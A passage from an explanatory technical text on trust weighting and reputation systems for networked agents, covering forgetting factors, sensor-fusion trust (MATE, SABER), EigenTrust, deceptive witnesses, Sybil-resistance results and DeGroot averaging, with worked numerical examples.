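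The drawback is that the score of an honest peer never settles down. If a peer is right with probability $p$, its discounted share of good reports, $r/(r+s)$, has a long-run variance of

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

For a peer that is right 90% of the time, a forgetting factor of 0.9 gives its estimated accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.07. Without forgetting, the standard deviation would be below 0.01 after 1,000 reports. The constants in the Beta score's formula pull it towards 0.5, which reduces its standard deviation to 0.057 and its average to 0.83. A score one standard deviation below that average gives the peer a log-odds weight of 1.24, and a score one standard deviation above gives 2.10, compared with the correct weight of 2.20.

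| Forgetting factor | Most reports remembered | Lies until score is below 0.5, after 50 good reports | Long-run average score of an honest peer that is right 90% of the time | Standard deviation of that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.079 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.83 | 0.057 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.044 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 34 | 0.89 | 0.021 |
| 1 (no forgetting) | no limit | 51 | 0.90 | approaches 0 |

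Forgetting old evidence also lets a dishonest peer recover its score quickly. With a factor of 0.9, a peer that has lied for a long time needs only seven good reports to get back above 0.5, so an attacker can alternate between lying and repairing its score.

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, examined when forgetting is justified. Forgetting can make predictions more accurate if the peer switches between different kinds of behaviour, but they found no established way to choose the decay factor. They cite one proposal to set it to $1-1/m$, where $m$ is roughly the number of reports over which behaviour stays the same, but the proposal includes no method for estimating $m$.

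ElSalamouny and colleagues favour modelling the switches with a *hidden Markov model*, in which the peer is always in one of several states that the others cannot see and moves between them with fixed probabilities. Suppose a peer is right 90% of the time in its honest state and 5% of the time in its lying state, and has a 1% chance of switching in each round. After a long run of good reports, one bad report lowers the predicted chance that the next will be good to 0.81, and a second lowers it to 0.46. Two lies are therefore enough to bring the prediction below 0.5, whereas with a forgetting factor of 0.9 it takes seven. An honest peer also makes two mistakes in a row about once in a hundred reports, but its predicted reliability recovers after a few good ones. The disadvantage is that the group has to know or estimate all of these probabilities, and an attacker has no reason to switch at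 random.

### Judging peers by distance from one's own estimate

If nobody ever learns the true answer, an agent judging its peers (the *learner*) can compare their reports with its own current estimate. Engineers have developed this method in detail for *diffusion networks*, in which agents take repeated measurements and share estimates with their neighbours after each one. *Diffusion Adaptation Over Networks* (Sayed, 2013) gives an ideal rule for the weights and a way to approximate it from data.

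When the agents measure a single number directly, each round has two steps. Agent $\ell$ first moves its old estimate $w_\ell$ a small way towards its new measurement $d_\ell$:

$$\psi_\ell = w_\ell + \mu_\ell\,(d_\ell - w_\ell)$$

The *step size* $\mu_\ell$ is a small number such as 0.1. Agent $k$ then takes a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' updated estimates $\psi_\ell$, with trust weights $a_{\ell k}$ that sum to one.

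If agent $\ell$'s measurements have noise variance $\sigma_\ell^2$, the first step adds noise with variance $\gamma_\ell^2 = \mu_\ell^2\sigma_\ell^2$ to its estimate. The *relative-variance rule* applies inverse-variance weights to this added noise:

$$a_{\ell k} = \frac{1/\gamma_\ell^2}{\sum_m 1/\gamma_m^2}$$

The sum runs over agent $k$'s neighbours and agent $k$ itself. If A, B and C, with variances of 1, 4 and 4, all use the same step size, they get weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If A doubled its step size, it would pass on four times as much noise variance, and all three would get equal weights. Sayed's full version also covers several unknowns, in which case $\gamma_\ell^2$ includes a factor for the size of the known inputs that link the unknowns to the measurements.

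In practice a learner doesn't know its neighbours' noise variances. The adaptive version of the rule estimates $\gamma_\ell^2$ from how far each neighbour's estimate moves. Once the network has settled, $w_\ell$ is close to the truth, so the move $\psi_\ell - w_\ell$ is mostly noise and its average square is about $\gamma_\ell^2$. Agent $k$ receives $\psi_\ell$ but not $w_\ell$, so it uses its own previous estimate $w_k$ instead. It then keeps a running average of the squared distance:

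$$\text{new } \gamma_{\ell k}^2 = (1-\nu)\cdot\text{old } \gamma_{\ell k}^2 + \nu\,(\psi_\ell - w_k)^2$$

Finally, it puts these estimates into the relative-variance rule. The number $1-\nu$ acts as a forgetting factor, so choosing $\nu$ involves the same compromise between reacting quickly and keeping the weights steady.

Zhao, Tu and Sayed (2011), in *Diffusion Adaptation Over Networks Under Imperfect Information Exchange and Non-Stationary Data*, explain why such rules are needed. Several older rules ignore how noisy each agent is, and they usually lose accuracy when messages between agents are noisy too. The weights also have to adapt when agents move around and their neighbours change. A message can reach one neighbour clearly and another garbled, so the same peer can deserve different weights from different learners. A learner accounts for this by measuring distances to the estimates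 in the form it receives them.

### When the learner or the majority is wrong

Replacing $w_\ell$ with $w_k$ is safe only if the two are close. If the learner's estimate is wrong, accurate peers look unreliable because they are far from it.

Suppose a fourth agent, D, has an instrument that reads 10 too high, a step size of 0.1 and a noise variance of 4. On its own it has settled at 20, while A, B and C are at about 10. When D meets them, its squared distance from each is about 100, while the average square of its own moves is only 0.04. D therefore gives itself 99.9% of the weight and stays at about 19.9.

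The fault can be harmless or cause a permanent error, depending on when it occurs. If the instrument breaks after D has joined the others at 10, each faulty measurement would move D's estimate by about 1. The mean square of D's own moves is then about 1, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 for its peers. D's weight on its own data falls below 1%, so its estimate stays close to 10.

For yes-or-no questions, a simple formula shows the effect of a poor judge. If a peer is right with probability $p$, the learner with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

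$$\tfrac12 + 2\,(p-\tfrac12)(q-\tfrac12)$$

A learner that is right 60% of the time still ranks its peers correctly, like the judge in the earlier example with five experts. If the learner is right only 40% of the time, the ranking reverses, because a peer with reliability 0.9 agrees with it 42% of the time and a peer with reliability 0.6 agrees with it 48% of the time.

Starting from the group's average instead of one agent's opinion helps only if most of the group is right. Suppose A reports the true value of 10 while B and C both report 13, without noise. The plain average is 12, so the squared distances are 4 for A and 1 each for B and C. Weighting each agent by the inverse of its squared distance gives A one ninth of the total weight and moves the estimate to 12.67. Repeating the calculation cuts A's share to less than 1% and moves the estimate to 12.98, so the group settles on the wrong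 answer and gives its only accurate member the lowest reputation.

Distance also misleads when peers are learning different things. Sayed's article deals only with agents that estimate the same quantity. If B accurately measures pollution in a district where the true level is 14, a learner in a district with a level of 10 will see a squared distance of at least 16 and treat B as a very noisy instrument. A low weight is reasonable for the learner's own estimate, but passing it on as B's reputation would be a mistake, because it is not evidence that B is unreliable. If B's district has a level of 10.5 instead, B may keep a substantial weight and pull the learner's estimate upwards. If peers differ in what they are good at, the group can keep a separate reputation for each skill.

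### Trust as a hidden state

MATE, which Hallyburton and Pajic tested at simulated junctions, treats trust as a state that can change at any time and that no sensor measures directly. The central computer keeps a Beta distribution for each agent and each *track*, an object it follows over time.

The computer first reduces the weight of old evidence by moving each distribution partway back to its initial form. If all values were equally likely at the start, this is the same calculation as Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor.

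The computer then compares each agent's report with what the agent should have seen, given the field of view the agent calculates from its own laser scans. It turns every match or mismatch into a *pseudomeasurement* of trust, which has a value $v$ and a confidence $c$, both between 0 and 1. The value $v$ is the computer's current trust in an object's track if the agent reported the object, and one minus that trust if the agent should have seen the object but missed it. The confidence $c$ is higher when the computer is more certain about the track.

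The computer adds $cv$ to the agent's count of good evidence and $b\,c\,(1-v)$ to its count of bad evidence. The multiplier $b$ is normally 1 but rises when $v$ is below a threshold, so that an agent loses trust faster than it gains it. For example, an agent with counts of 8 and 2 has a trust of 0.8. If it reports an object with a trust of only 0.2 ($v = 0.2$) at full confidence ($c = 1$), its own trust drops to 0.75 with $b = 1$ and to 0.65 with $b = 3$. A credible report, with $v = 0.9$, would raise it only to 0.81. The larger multiplier partly offsets how quickly agents regain trust under a plain forgetting factor, but it also increases the trust lost through honest mistakes.

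Trust in a track depends in turn on which agents report it and how much trust the computer assigns them. In each round, the computer therefore updates the trust values of the tracks and then those of the agents. Hallyburton and Pajic could not prove that this process converges, because an attack can begin at any time, but it converged consistently in their experiments. Starting values can also encode prior knowledge, so a few well-protected agents can outweigh a larger number of unknown ones.

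When the computer updates an object's position, it multiplies each agent's correction by the agent's trust, raised to an adjustable power. MATE also detected a subtler attack than the phantom objects described earlier. One of four agents left two objects out of its reports. The fused estimate barely changed because the other agents could see the objects, so a system that looked only for damage to that estimate would have missed the attack. In MATE, the hiding agent's trust still fell quickly.

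*Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) adapts the method to drones without a central computer. Each drone keeps its own trust estimates and fuses data by covariance intersection, with weights proportional to trust. In a simulation with 25 drones, precision (the share of tracked objects that were real) fell when some drones began to report nonexistent objects, then returned to its earlier level as the other drones stopped trusting them.

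The number of active drones also varied, from 10 to 50. Trust estimates became more accurate as the drones' views overlapped more. In one layout of ten drones, one drone's view didn't overlap with any other's, so the system had no evidence about its trustworthiness.

### One lie among many true reports

MATE gives each agent a single trust score based on all the objects it reports. An attacker can exploit this by lying about one object and telling the truth about the rest. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *evidence dilution*. Suppose a car correctly reports nineteen objects in every frame but always hides an oncoming vehicle. Its Beta score tends towards 0.95, the same as an honest car that misses one object in twenty at random. Watching the car for longer doesn't help, because the ratio of true reports to lies stays the same.

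Liu and colleagues' system, SABER, keeps MATE's overall trust score and adds a separate score for each suspicious pairing of an agent with an object. If an agent hid the same vehicle for ten frames, a plain Beta score for that pair would be 1/12, or about 0.08, however many other objects the agent had reported correctly.

Honest sensors also make many mistakes, so SABER first screens for persistent ones. For each pair it keeps a running total $S$, which rises when the agent misses an object that it should have seen and falls when it reports the object:

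$$S \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; S + \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right) \text{ after a miss}, \qquad S \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; S + \ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right) \text{ after a report}$$

Here $p_0$ is the usual frequency of misses among honest agents and $p_1$ is the higher frequency that the screen should detect. If these are 0.1 and 0.5, each miss adds 1.61 and each report subtracts 0.59. With a threshold of 4, three misses in a row trigger a closer check, and an occasional correct report does not erase the evidence. A similar screen looks for objects that only the suspect reports. Both screens consider only objects near at least one vehicle, because most honest errors involve distant ones.

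For the closer check, SABER uses the other agents' reports to estimate whether the object exists. It excludes the suspect's current reports and any effect of the suspect's past reports on the others' reputations. If the remaining reports give a probability $q$ that the object exists, the evidence counts in proportion to $|2q-1|$, so it has no effect when $q=1/2$. SABER also adds the contradictions saved during screening. The suspect's final trust cannot exceed its lowest score on any pair under closer check.

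Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 688 attacks in simulated traffic scenes with three to five vehicles, including one attacker. The table shows how often each system flagged the attacker and how often it flagged an honest vehicle when the vehicles shared lists of objects and the attacker lied about one object.

| Attack | Length in frames | MATE: attackers flagged | MATE: honest flagged | SABER: attackers flagged | SABER: honest flagged |
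|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a real object | 5 | 99.5% | 16.5% | 75.3% | 3.1% |
| | 10 | 97.2% | 14.5% | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| | 20 | 88.7% | 13.8% | 93.2% | 6.8% |
| Inventing an object | 5 | 19.5% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| | 7 | 14.2% | 13.1% | 26.6% | 5.0% |
| | 10 | 11.4% | 10.1% | 100% | 5.6% |
| | 20 | 14.2% | 11.6% | 98.4% | 7.5% |

MATE flagged most vehicles that hid an object, but also many honest ones. It barely distinguished vehicles that invented an object from honest ones, partly because the attacker's own reports raised MATE's trust in the invented object. Quadrupling MATE's penalties raised its detection of ten-frame inventions to 35.6%, but it then flagged 32% of honest vehicles. These results are compatible with MATE's success in its original tests, which measured errors in the fused picture and included attackers that invented many objects. Such attackers are easier to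 detect than a single lie.

Liu and colleagues removed parts of SABER one at a time to see which mattered. Merging the pair scores into one score per agent reduced detection of ten-frame inventions from 100% to 75%. Letting the suspect's own reports count as evidence about the object reduced detection to zero. Some of that loss came from applying the same cut-off to scores on a different scale. But even with a cut-off chosen separately for each version, the reduced versions flagged more honest vehicles than full SABER when they had to catch at least 90% of attackers.

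SABER almost always missed invented objects that lasted five frames. The attackers' scores were lower than those of most honest vehicles but had not yet fallen below the cut-off of 0.1. A higher cut-off would catch more attackers but also flag more honest vehicles. An attacker that knows the rule could avoid detection by lying in short bursts or switching repeatedly to new objects, because SABER does not combine suspicion across objects.

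Detection was also less reliable when vehicles shared the internal features of their neural networks instead of lists of objects. Against one standard attack on these features, SABER flagged 48.7% of vehicles that tried to hide an object and 55.6% of those that tried to invent one. These figures understate how well it detects successful attacks, because many attacks failed to change what the vehicle appeared to report.

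The tests reset all trust scores every 30 frames, so they do not show how SABER would handle an attacker with a long good record. They also include only one attacker at a time. SABER still needs honest witnesses. If only one honest vehicle can see the disputed spot and it has about the same trust score as the attacker, SABER cannot determine which of them is lying.

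## Reputation built from what peers say about one another

An agent can judge a peer from its own experience only if the two have dealt with each other. In a network of 1,000 agents, an agent that has dealt with 20 others has no record of 98% of the network. If it asks those 20 for their opinions, and each of them has dealt with 20 more, it can learn about up to 400 others.

A *rating* is one peer's opinion of another. An agent that relies on ratings learns about its peers second-hand, and a rating can be mistaken or dishonest like any other report. If every rating counted equally, a dishonest agent could improve its reputation by getting enough peers to praise it. Ratings therefore need weights, and an obvious choice is to weight each rating by the reputation of the peer that gives it. But that reputation also depends on ratings, so the definition of reputation is circular.

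### EigenTrust

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, solved the circular definition for file-sharing networks, where peers download files from one another and some peers hand out fakes. Peer $i$ starts by subtracting its bad downloads from peer $j$ from its good ones, which gives $s_{ij}$. It replaces negative results with zero and divides by the total:

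$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik},0)}$$

These *normalised local trust* values sum to one, so a peer can't give an accomplice unlimited trust by claiming a million good downloads.

Peer $i$ then asks its acquaintances about peer $k$ and weights each answer by its trust in the acquaintance, which gives $\sum_j c_{ij}c_{jk}$. Repeating this multiplication brings in friends of friends, then their friends, and so on. In a well-connected network, the result converges to the same values $t_k$ whichever peer starts:

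$$t_k = \sum_j t_j\,c_{jk}$$

A peer's global trust is thus the sum of the ratings it receives, each weighted by the rater's global trust. Kamvar and colleagues compare this to a visitor who moves from peer $i$ to peer $j$ with probability $c_{ij}$. The visitor spends the most time at the most trusted peers.

The full method reserves a share $a$ of all trust for *pre-trusted peers*, such as the network's founders:

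$$t_k = (1-a)\sum_j t_j\,c_{jk} + a\,p_k$$

The numbers $p_k$ sum to one and are zero for everyone except the pre-trusted peers. At each step, the wandering visitor jumps back to a pre-trusted peer with probability $a$. If a peer has no positive ratings to give, its trust goes to the pre-trusted peers. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the values settled in fewer than ten rounds.

EigenTrust values sum to one, so a group could use them directly as trust weights, but they reflect the number of downloads as well as reliability. A peer with 100 good downloads and 20 bad ones gets $s = 80$, while one with ten good downloads and no bad ones gets 10. The Beta score would rank the second peer higher, at 0.92 against 0.83. Normalising also discards information, because a stranger and a known cheat both get zero.

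### Two peers that rate only each other

Suppose A gives 0.8 of its trust to B and 0.2 to C, which once sent A a few good files. B gives all its trust to A. C and D rate only each other, and D has never served anyone else.

Each peer starts with a trust of 0.25. Without a reserved share, A passes a fifth of its trust to C in every round, and none of it comes back. A and B together hold 0.5 at the start, 0.4 after two rounds and 0.05 after twenty. Eventually C and D hold all the trust.

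Now suppose that A is pre-trusted and $a = 0.2$. The equations become

$$t_A = 0.2 + 0.8\,t_B, \quad t_B = 0.64\,t_A, \quad t_C = 0.16\,t_A + 0.8\,t_D, \quad t_D = 0.8\,t_C$$

The table gives the solution, along with the values for a larger reserved share.

| Peer | No reserved share | $a = 0.2$ | $a = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (pre-trusted) | 0 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
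| D | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The reserved share limits but does not eliminate what C and D gain from praising each other. With $a = 0.2$, they hold 0.33 between them, whereas if they had rated nobody, C would have 0.09 and D would have nothing.

The total trust of a closed group like this one is $(1-a)/a$ times the trust it receives from outsiders' ratings. Here A sends 0.2 × 0.41 = 0.082, and four times that is 0.33. The number of members doesn't appear in the formula, so C and D would gain nothing by adding more accomplices, real or fake.

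A larger share shrinks the group's total further, but it also makes the values depend more on who was pre-trusted and less on the ratings. The choice of pre-trusted peers is critical, because A and B would have ended with values of zero if C had been the pre-trusted peer.

### Good files from dishonest raters

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations where peers chose download sources in proportion to trust. When 40% of the peers were malicious and praised one another in a closed chain, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Most of the remaining fakes came from honest peers' mistakes.

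More careful attackers did better. In a network where 20 of the 73 peers were malicious, they did the most harm by sending good files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads fake. In another group, some members, the spies, sent only good files and used the trust they earned to vouch for others that sent only fakes. For 500 good uploads, this group got about 5,000 fakes downloaded, compared with about 2,500 for attackers that each mixed good files with fakes.

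EigenTrust assumes that peers who supply authentic files also tend to give honest ratings, and the spies exploit this assumption. They never send fake files, so no bad download counts against them.

The simulations also assume the network calculates the trust values correctly. To stop peers from inventing their own scores, the design has several other peers calculate each value and take a majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a group controlling over 40% of the network could distort these votes. EigenTrust is still a common baseline, including in experiments with language-model agents.

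### False testimony

One remedy for spies is to judge the ratings a peer gives separately from its other behaviour. *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management* (Yu and Singh, 2003) does this with *witnesses*, agents that have dealt with the peer being assessed. An agent finds witnesses by asking its neighbours, who either answer from experience or refer it to someone else. Witnesses may report only what they have observed themselves, so that no observation counts twice.

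Yu and Singh model three kinds of lie about a peer whose true rating is $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Kind of lie | Rating given | Example with $x = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | $1 - x$ | 0.40 |
| Exaggerated praise | $x + \alpha(1 - x)$ | 0.64 |
| Exaggerated criticism | $x - \alpha x/(1-\alpha)$ | 0.53 |

A witness's testimony divides one unit of belief between "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided". Suppose a witness puts 0.8 on "trustworthy" and 0.2 on "undecided". If the agent gives that witness a weight of one half, it reads the testimony as 0.4 on "trustworthy" and 0.6 on "undecided". The agent therefore treats a discredited witness as having no opinion, rather than assuming the opposite of its testimony.

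Every witness starts with a weight of 1. Once the agent has dealt with the peer itself, it compares its own rating $\rho$ with the testimony, converted to a probability $q$. In the simplest version of the rule, based on a method for weighting expert advice called *weighted majority*, it then updates the weight:

$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight} \times \left(1 - \frac{|q-\rho|}{2}\right)$$

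A witness that rates a peer 0.1 when it deserves 0.9 loses 40% of its weight, and after five such lies it has 8% left. A witness that exaggerates with $\alpha = 0.1$ loses at most about 6% each time. A witness that reverses its rating of a peer that deserves 0.5 loses no weight, because the reversed rating is the same as the honest one. The multiplier never exceeds 1, so a witness can't regain lost weight, even if it reported honestly and its experience simply differed.

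In simulations with 100 agents, ten reversed their ratings, ten exaggerated praise and ten exaggerated criticism. The average error in agents' predictions about their peers fell from 0.31 to about 0.17 after 5,000 rounds and below 0.05 after 8,000. By round 5,000, the average weight given to witnesses who reversed their ratings had fallen to about 0.2, while honest witnesses had lost almost no weight. Learning how much weight to give each witness reduced the error more than adding witnesses did. At round 5,000, using six witnesses instead of one reduced the error only from 0.20 to 0.17.

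Yu and Singh assume that witnesses behave consistently. They expect the method to work on occasional liars too, but their simulations did not include any. A witness could tell the truth about minor peers and lie only about the one that matters. An agent also can't check what witnesses said about a peer until it has dealt with that peer, so the method is slowest to help where agents most need second-hand ratings.

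### Praise, accusations and new names

False praise works better than false accusations against some systems. EigenTrust replaces negative ratings with zero, so if peer A falsely accuses peer C, C loses the trust it was getting from A but keeps what it gets from D. The same rule weakens true warnings, because even if fifty peers received viruses from C and withheld their trust, they couldn't cancel D's praise.

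When newcomers score higher than known cheats, a cheat can raise its score by returning under a new name. *Attacks and Defences*, a textbook chapter, calls this *whitewashing*. With a Beta score, a peer with one good report and eight bad ones could raise its score from 0.18 to 0.5 by rejoining.

EigenTrust removes this incentive by giving newcomers zero trust. Honest newcomers could never earn trust if nobody downloaded from them, so Kamvar and colleagues send 10% of downloads to peers with zero trust. An attacker can exploit this by creating many Sybil identities and discarding each one after it sends a fake file. If 1,000 fake newcomers compete with ten honest ones, the honest ones together get about 0.1% of all downloads.

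Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new name harder to obtain, for instance by asking newcomers to read distorted text that computers of the time could not read. Current AI models can read such text, so a different barrier would now be needed, such as a deposit or proof of identity.

### Copying the whole network

In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, except for trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score. A *symmetric* function depends only on the pattern of ratings, so if the peers swapped names, their scores would move with the names.

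In the proof, an attacker copies the entire network. Suppose D invents four names, A′, B′, C′ and D′, and has them rate one another exactly as A, B, C and D do. Swapping each peer with its copy leaves the pattern of ratings unchanged, so a symmetric function must give A′ the same score as A. D controls A′, so it now has a name with as high a score as any honest peer, without having served anyone.

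EigenTrust is symmetric if it has no pre-trusted peers and everyone starts with equal trust. If A is pre-trusted, the copies get no trust, because trust enters the network at A and no rating leads from the original half to the copy. Pre-trusting A therefore defeats this attack but does not make EigenTrust Sybil-proof, since C and D still gained by praising each other when A was pre-trusted.

### Scores that depend on who is asking

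Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which asymmetric rules with scores based on paths or flows are Sybil-proof. Under such rules, each agent calculates its own scores, starting from the peers it knows directly.

One path rule scores a peer by multiplying the ratings along the best path to it. If A trusts C at 0.2 and no rating can exceed 1, any name that A can reach only through C scores at most 0.2. C can invent as many names as it likes, but none will score higher than C.

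A flow rule treats ratings as pipes of different capacities. A peer's score is the *maximum flow*, the largest amount that can run from the judging agent to that peer through all the pipes together. Suppose A's pipe to B has a capacity of 8 and its pipe to C has a capacity of 2. If C claims to trust D at 1,000, D still scores 2, because everything that reaches D must pass through the pipe from A to C.

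These rules need a trustworthy starting point, which can be the judging agent's own experience. They also need chains of genuine ratings between honest peers, because a peer with no path of ratings from the judging agent gets no score. Two agents with different acquaintances can score the same peer differently, so the network has no single ranking.

Many Sybil identities together can have a large effect even if none can outscore its creator. Suppose A weights reports in proportion to maximum flow, and B scores 8 while C scores 2. If only B and C report, B gets 80% of the weight. If C invents ten names, each also scores 2, and B's share falls to 8/30, or 27%. For weighted averages, the rule must therefore limit the total score of all the names C controls.

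### When agents can spend their reputation

Sybil identities are even more useful when a good score entitles each identity to something. *Accounting Mechanisms for Distributed Work Systems* (Seuken, Tang and Parkes, 2010) studies networks in which agents work for one another without payment, for example by sharing files. An *accounting mechanism* estimates how much work each agent has given and received, and agents prefer to help those that have given more than they received. An agent raises its score by working and lowers it by accepting help.

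When agents report the work they have done for one another, each report counts in favour of the agent that did the work and against the agent that received it. Seuken and colleagues show how agents can exploit this in BarterCast, a mechanism that uses maximum flow and accepts the larger of two conflicting reports. In one example, an agent falsely claims to have done ten units of work for each of three others and raises its score from 0 to 30. In another, an agent that did two units of work for a rival claims five, which raises its own score from 0 to 3 and lowers the rival's from 0 to −3.

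Their remedy, Drop-Edge, ignores reports from the agents that are currently competing for help. An agent then can't gain by lying about its work, and the mechanism loses little information in a large network. With 50 randomly chosen competitors among 100,000 agents, it misses on average less than 0.05% of an agent's net contribution.

Drop-Edge stops agents from lying under their own names, but not from inventing new ones. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, argued that no accounting mechanism can prevent this if it meets four conditions:

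- Agents with no recorded work do not affect anyone else's score.
- From the judging agent's point of view, renaming the others does not change their scores.
- A single report from a known agent can be enough to raise a stranger's score.
- No agent can gain by misreporting work under its own name.

Suppose agent $i$ knows $j$ but not $k$. If $k$ works for $j$ and $j$ reports it, $k$'s score can rise enough for $i$ to help $k$. Now $j$ invents a name $s$ and makes the same report about it. Agent $i$ knew nothing about $k$ or $s$ before the reports, so it must treat them alike, and $s$ receives help even though no one did the reported work. When $s$ has used up its score, $j$ invents another name. Seuken and Parkes call an attack *strongly beneficial* if it requires no work, or if the work gained per unit of work done grows without limit as the attacker repeats it.

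They also offer a partial defence, which recalculates an agent's score with every possible set of up to $K$ agents removed and keeps the lowest result. If an agent's influence also depends on how much work it has done, no attack with $K$ or fewer Sybil identities can be strongly beneficial. But attackers can still make limited gains, and honest agents get no credit if too few others can vouch for them.

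In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) found a gap in the impossibility proof. Agent $i$ believes $j$ only because $j$ has done real work for it, so they subtract that work from the attack's gain. If $j$ worked ten units for $i$ and one Sybil identity then receives ten units of help, the net gain is zero. Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction.

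The impossibility returns if the mechanism also ensures that adding a second Sybil identity doesn't lower the score of the first. BarterCast meets this condition. If every new name can claim ten units of help, 100 names receive 1,000 units for the same ten units of work. The correction therefore changes the theorem more than the practical warning, because Seuken and Parkes had already described an attacker that keeps replacing used-up names.

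Stannat and colleagues also worked backwards from the condition to find rules that resist such attacks. The most important requirement is that several names supported by the same agent must together receive no more than one name would. The total score of a long chain of names must also stay finite, and no agent may score higher than the weakest link on the path to it. These three requirements, together with two further conditions, rule out strongly beneficial attacks, at least when one measures gains and costs in reputation.

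Limiting an attacker's reputation does not always limit the work it receives. Stannat and colleagues give the example of personalised PageRank, which scores peers by a random walk from the judging agent. Its scores can't exceed 1, but an attacker can still gain unlimited work by creating one Sybil identity and exchanging very high ratings with it. "Resistant" is also a weak guarantee, because it only requires the ratio of work received to work given to stay finite. An attacker could still receive 100 units of work for every unit it gives.

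### Tolerating Sybil identities

Some designs accept that fake names will exist and limit what anyone can gain from them. In theory this is possible even in very large networks. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol in which each honest user's worst-case loss does not depend on the number of users.

In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) apply this approach to online communities that reward members for their contributions. They conjecture that no decentralised reputation system can simultaneously handle every kind of contribution, do without trusted authorities and fully resist Sybil attacks. MeritRank does the first two, but only limits the gain from a Sybil attack relative to the reputation the attacker earned honestly.

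Like EigenTrust, MeritRank divides each rating by the total that the rater has given, so ten names behind C share the trust that C passes on instead of each receiving all of it. MeritRank also reduces scores in ways that Nasrulin and colleagues call *decay*.

*Transitivity decay* ends each random walk with probability $\alpha$ at every step, so trust fades with distance. Suppose a name's score is the probability that a walk reaches it, and C invents a long chain of names, each of which rates only the next. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the first name gets 60% of C's score, the second 36% and the fifth 8%. Even an endless chain adds a total of 1.5 times C's own score. This is the factor $(1-a)/a$ that limited the closed group in EigenTrust, with $\alpha$ in place of $a$.

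*Connectivity decay* multiplies a peer's score by $1-\beta$ if nearly all walks to it pass through one intermediate peer. This lowers the scores of Sybil identities, which are usually reached through their creator, but also those of honest newcomers with only one contact.

Nasrulin and colleagues simulated attacks on ratings from the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation that runs a cryptocurrency. The data covered about three years and 2,057 members. The attacker, one of the ten members with the highest reputations, added Sybil identities every week after week 20. Transitivity decay limited the attacker's gains however many identities it added. Connectivity decay reduced the gains further and changed the scores less than transitivity decay did. The simulations measured how far decay moved the scores from their original values, but not whether the scores still identified the best contributors.

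A third kind of decay, which gives older ratings less weight, made the attacks more profitable. Discounting old ratings helps when a reliable peer becomes unreliable, but here it favoured whoever had the newest ratings, and the attacker could create new names with new ratings every week.

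## How trust weights become influence when agents average repeatedly

An agent's influence equals its trust weight only if the agents share their reports once. If they keep sharing, its influence depends on the trust weights of the whole network, even those of agents it has no direct contact with.

### DeGroot averaging

The standard model of repeated sharing dates from 1974, when the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed it. Each agent's first estimate is its own report. In every round, it replaces its estimate with a weighted average of its neighbours' estimates from the previous round, and it may include its own:

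$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j T_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the trust weight that agent $i$ gives agent $j$. Each agent's weights sum to one and stay the same in every round.

Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, give a small example with three agents. A gives half its weight to B and half to C, B gives all its weight to A, and C gives all its weight to B. Each row of the trust matrix holds one agent's weights:

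$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If A, B and C start with the reports from the first example, 10.6, 8.3 and 12.1, their estimates develop as follows:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.60 | 8.30 | 12.10 |
| 1 | 10.20 | 10.60 | 8.30 |
| 2 | 9.45 | 10.20 | 10.60 |
| 3 | 10.40 | 9.45 | 10.20 |
| 10 | 9.95 | 9.99 | 10.02 |

All three estimates approach 9.98, which is 2/5 of A's report plus 2/5 of B's and 1/5 of C's. These shares are the agents' influences, and they follow from the matrix alone. Write $s_i$ for agent $i$'s influence, so that the final estimate is the sum of all $s_i x_i(0)$. The agents would reach the same final estimate if they started from their round-1 estimates instead. For this to hold whatever the reports are, the influences must satisfy

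$$s_j = \sum_i s_i\,T_{ij}$$

In the example, this gives $s_A = s_B$, $s_B = s_A/2 + s_C$ and $s_C = s_A/2$. Since the influences sum to one, they are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. EigenTrust uses the same equation to calculate global trust. An agent is influential if influential agents trust it, so the total weight it receives can be a misleading measure of its influence. B receives a total weight of 1.5 and A only 1, but they have equal influence because most of the weight B receives comes from C, the least influential agent.

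The estimates converge to a single value if a chain of trust leads from every agent to every other and the estimates do not cycle, as they would if two agents kept adopting each other's latest estimate. Given these chains of trust, one agent that puts some weight on its own estimate is enough to prevent cycling. DeGroot agents also do not correct for hearing the same information several times, so they double-count it.

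### Well-connected agents gain extra influence

Suppose A, B and C all hear one another and use the inverse-variance weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. They agree after one round, and each agent's influence equals its trust weight. The result changes when some agents can't hear each other.

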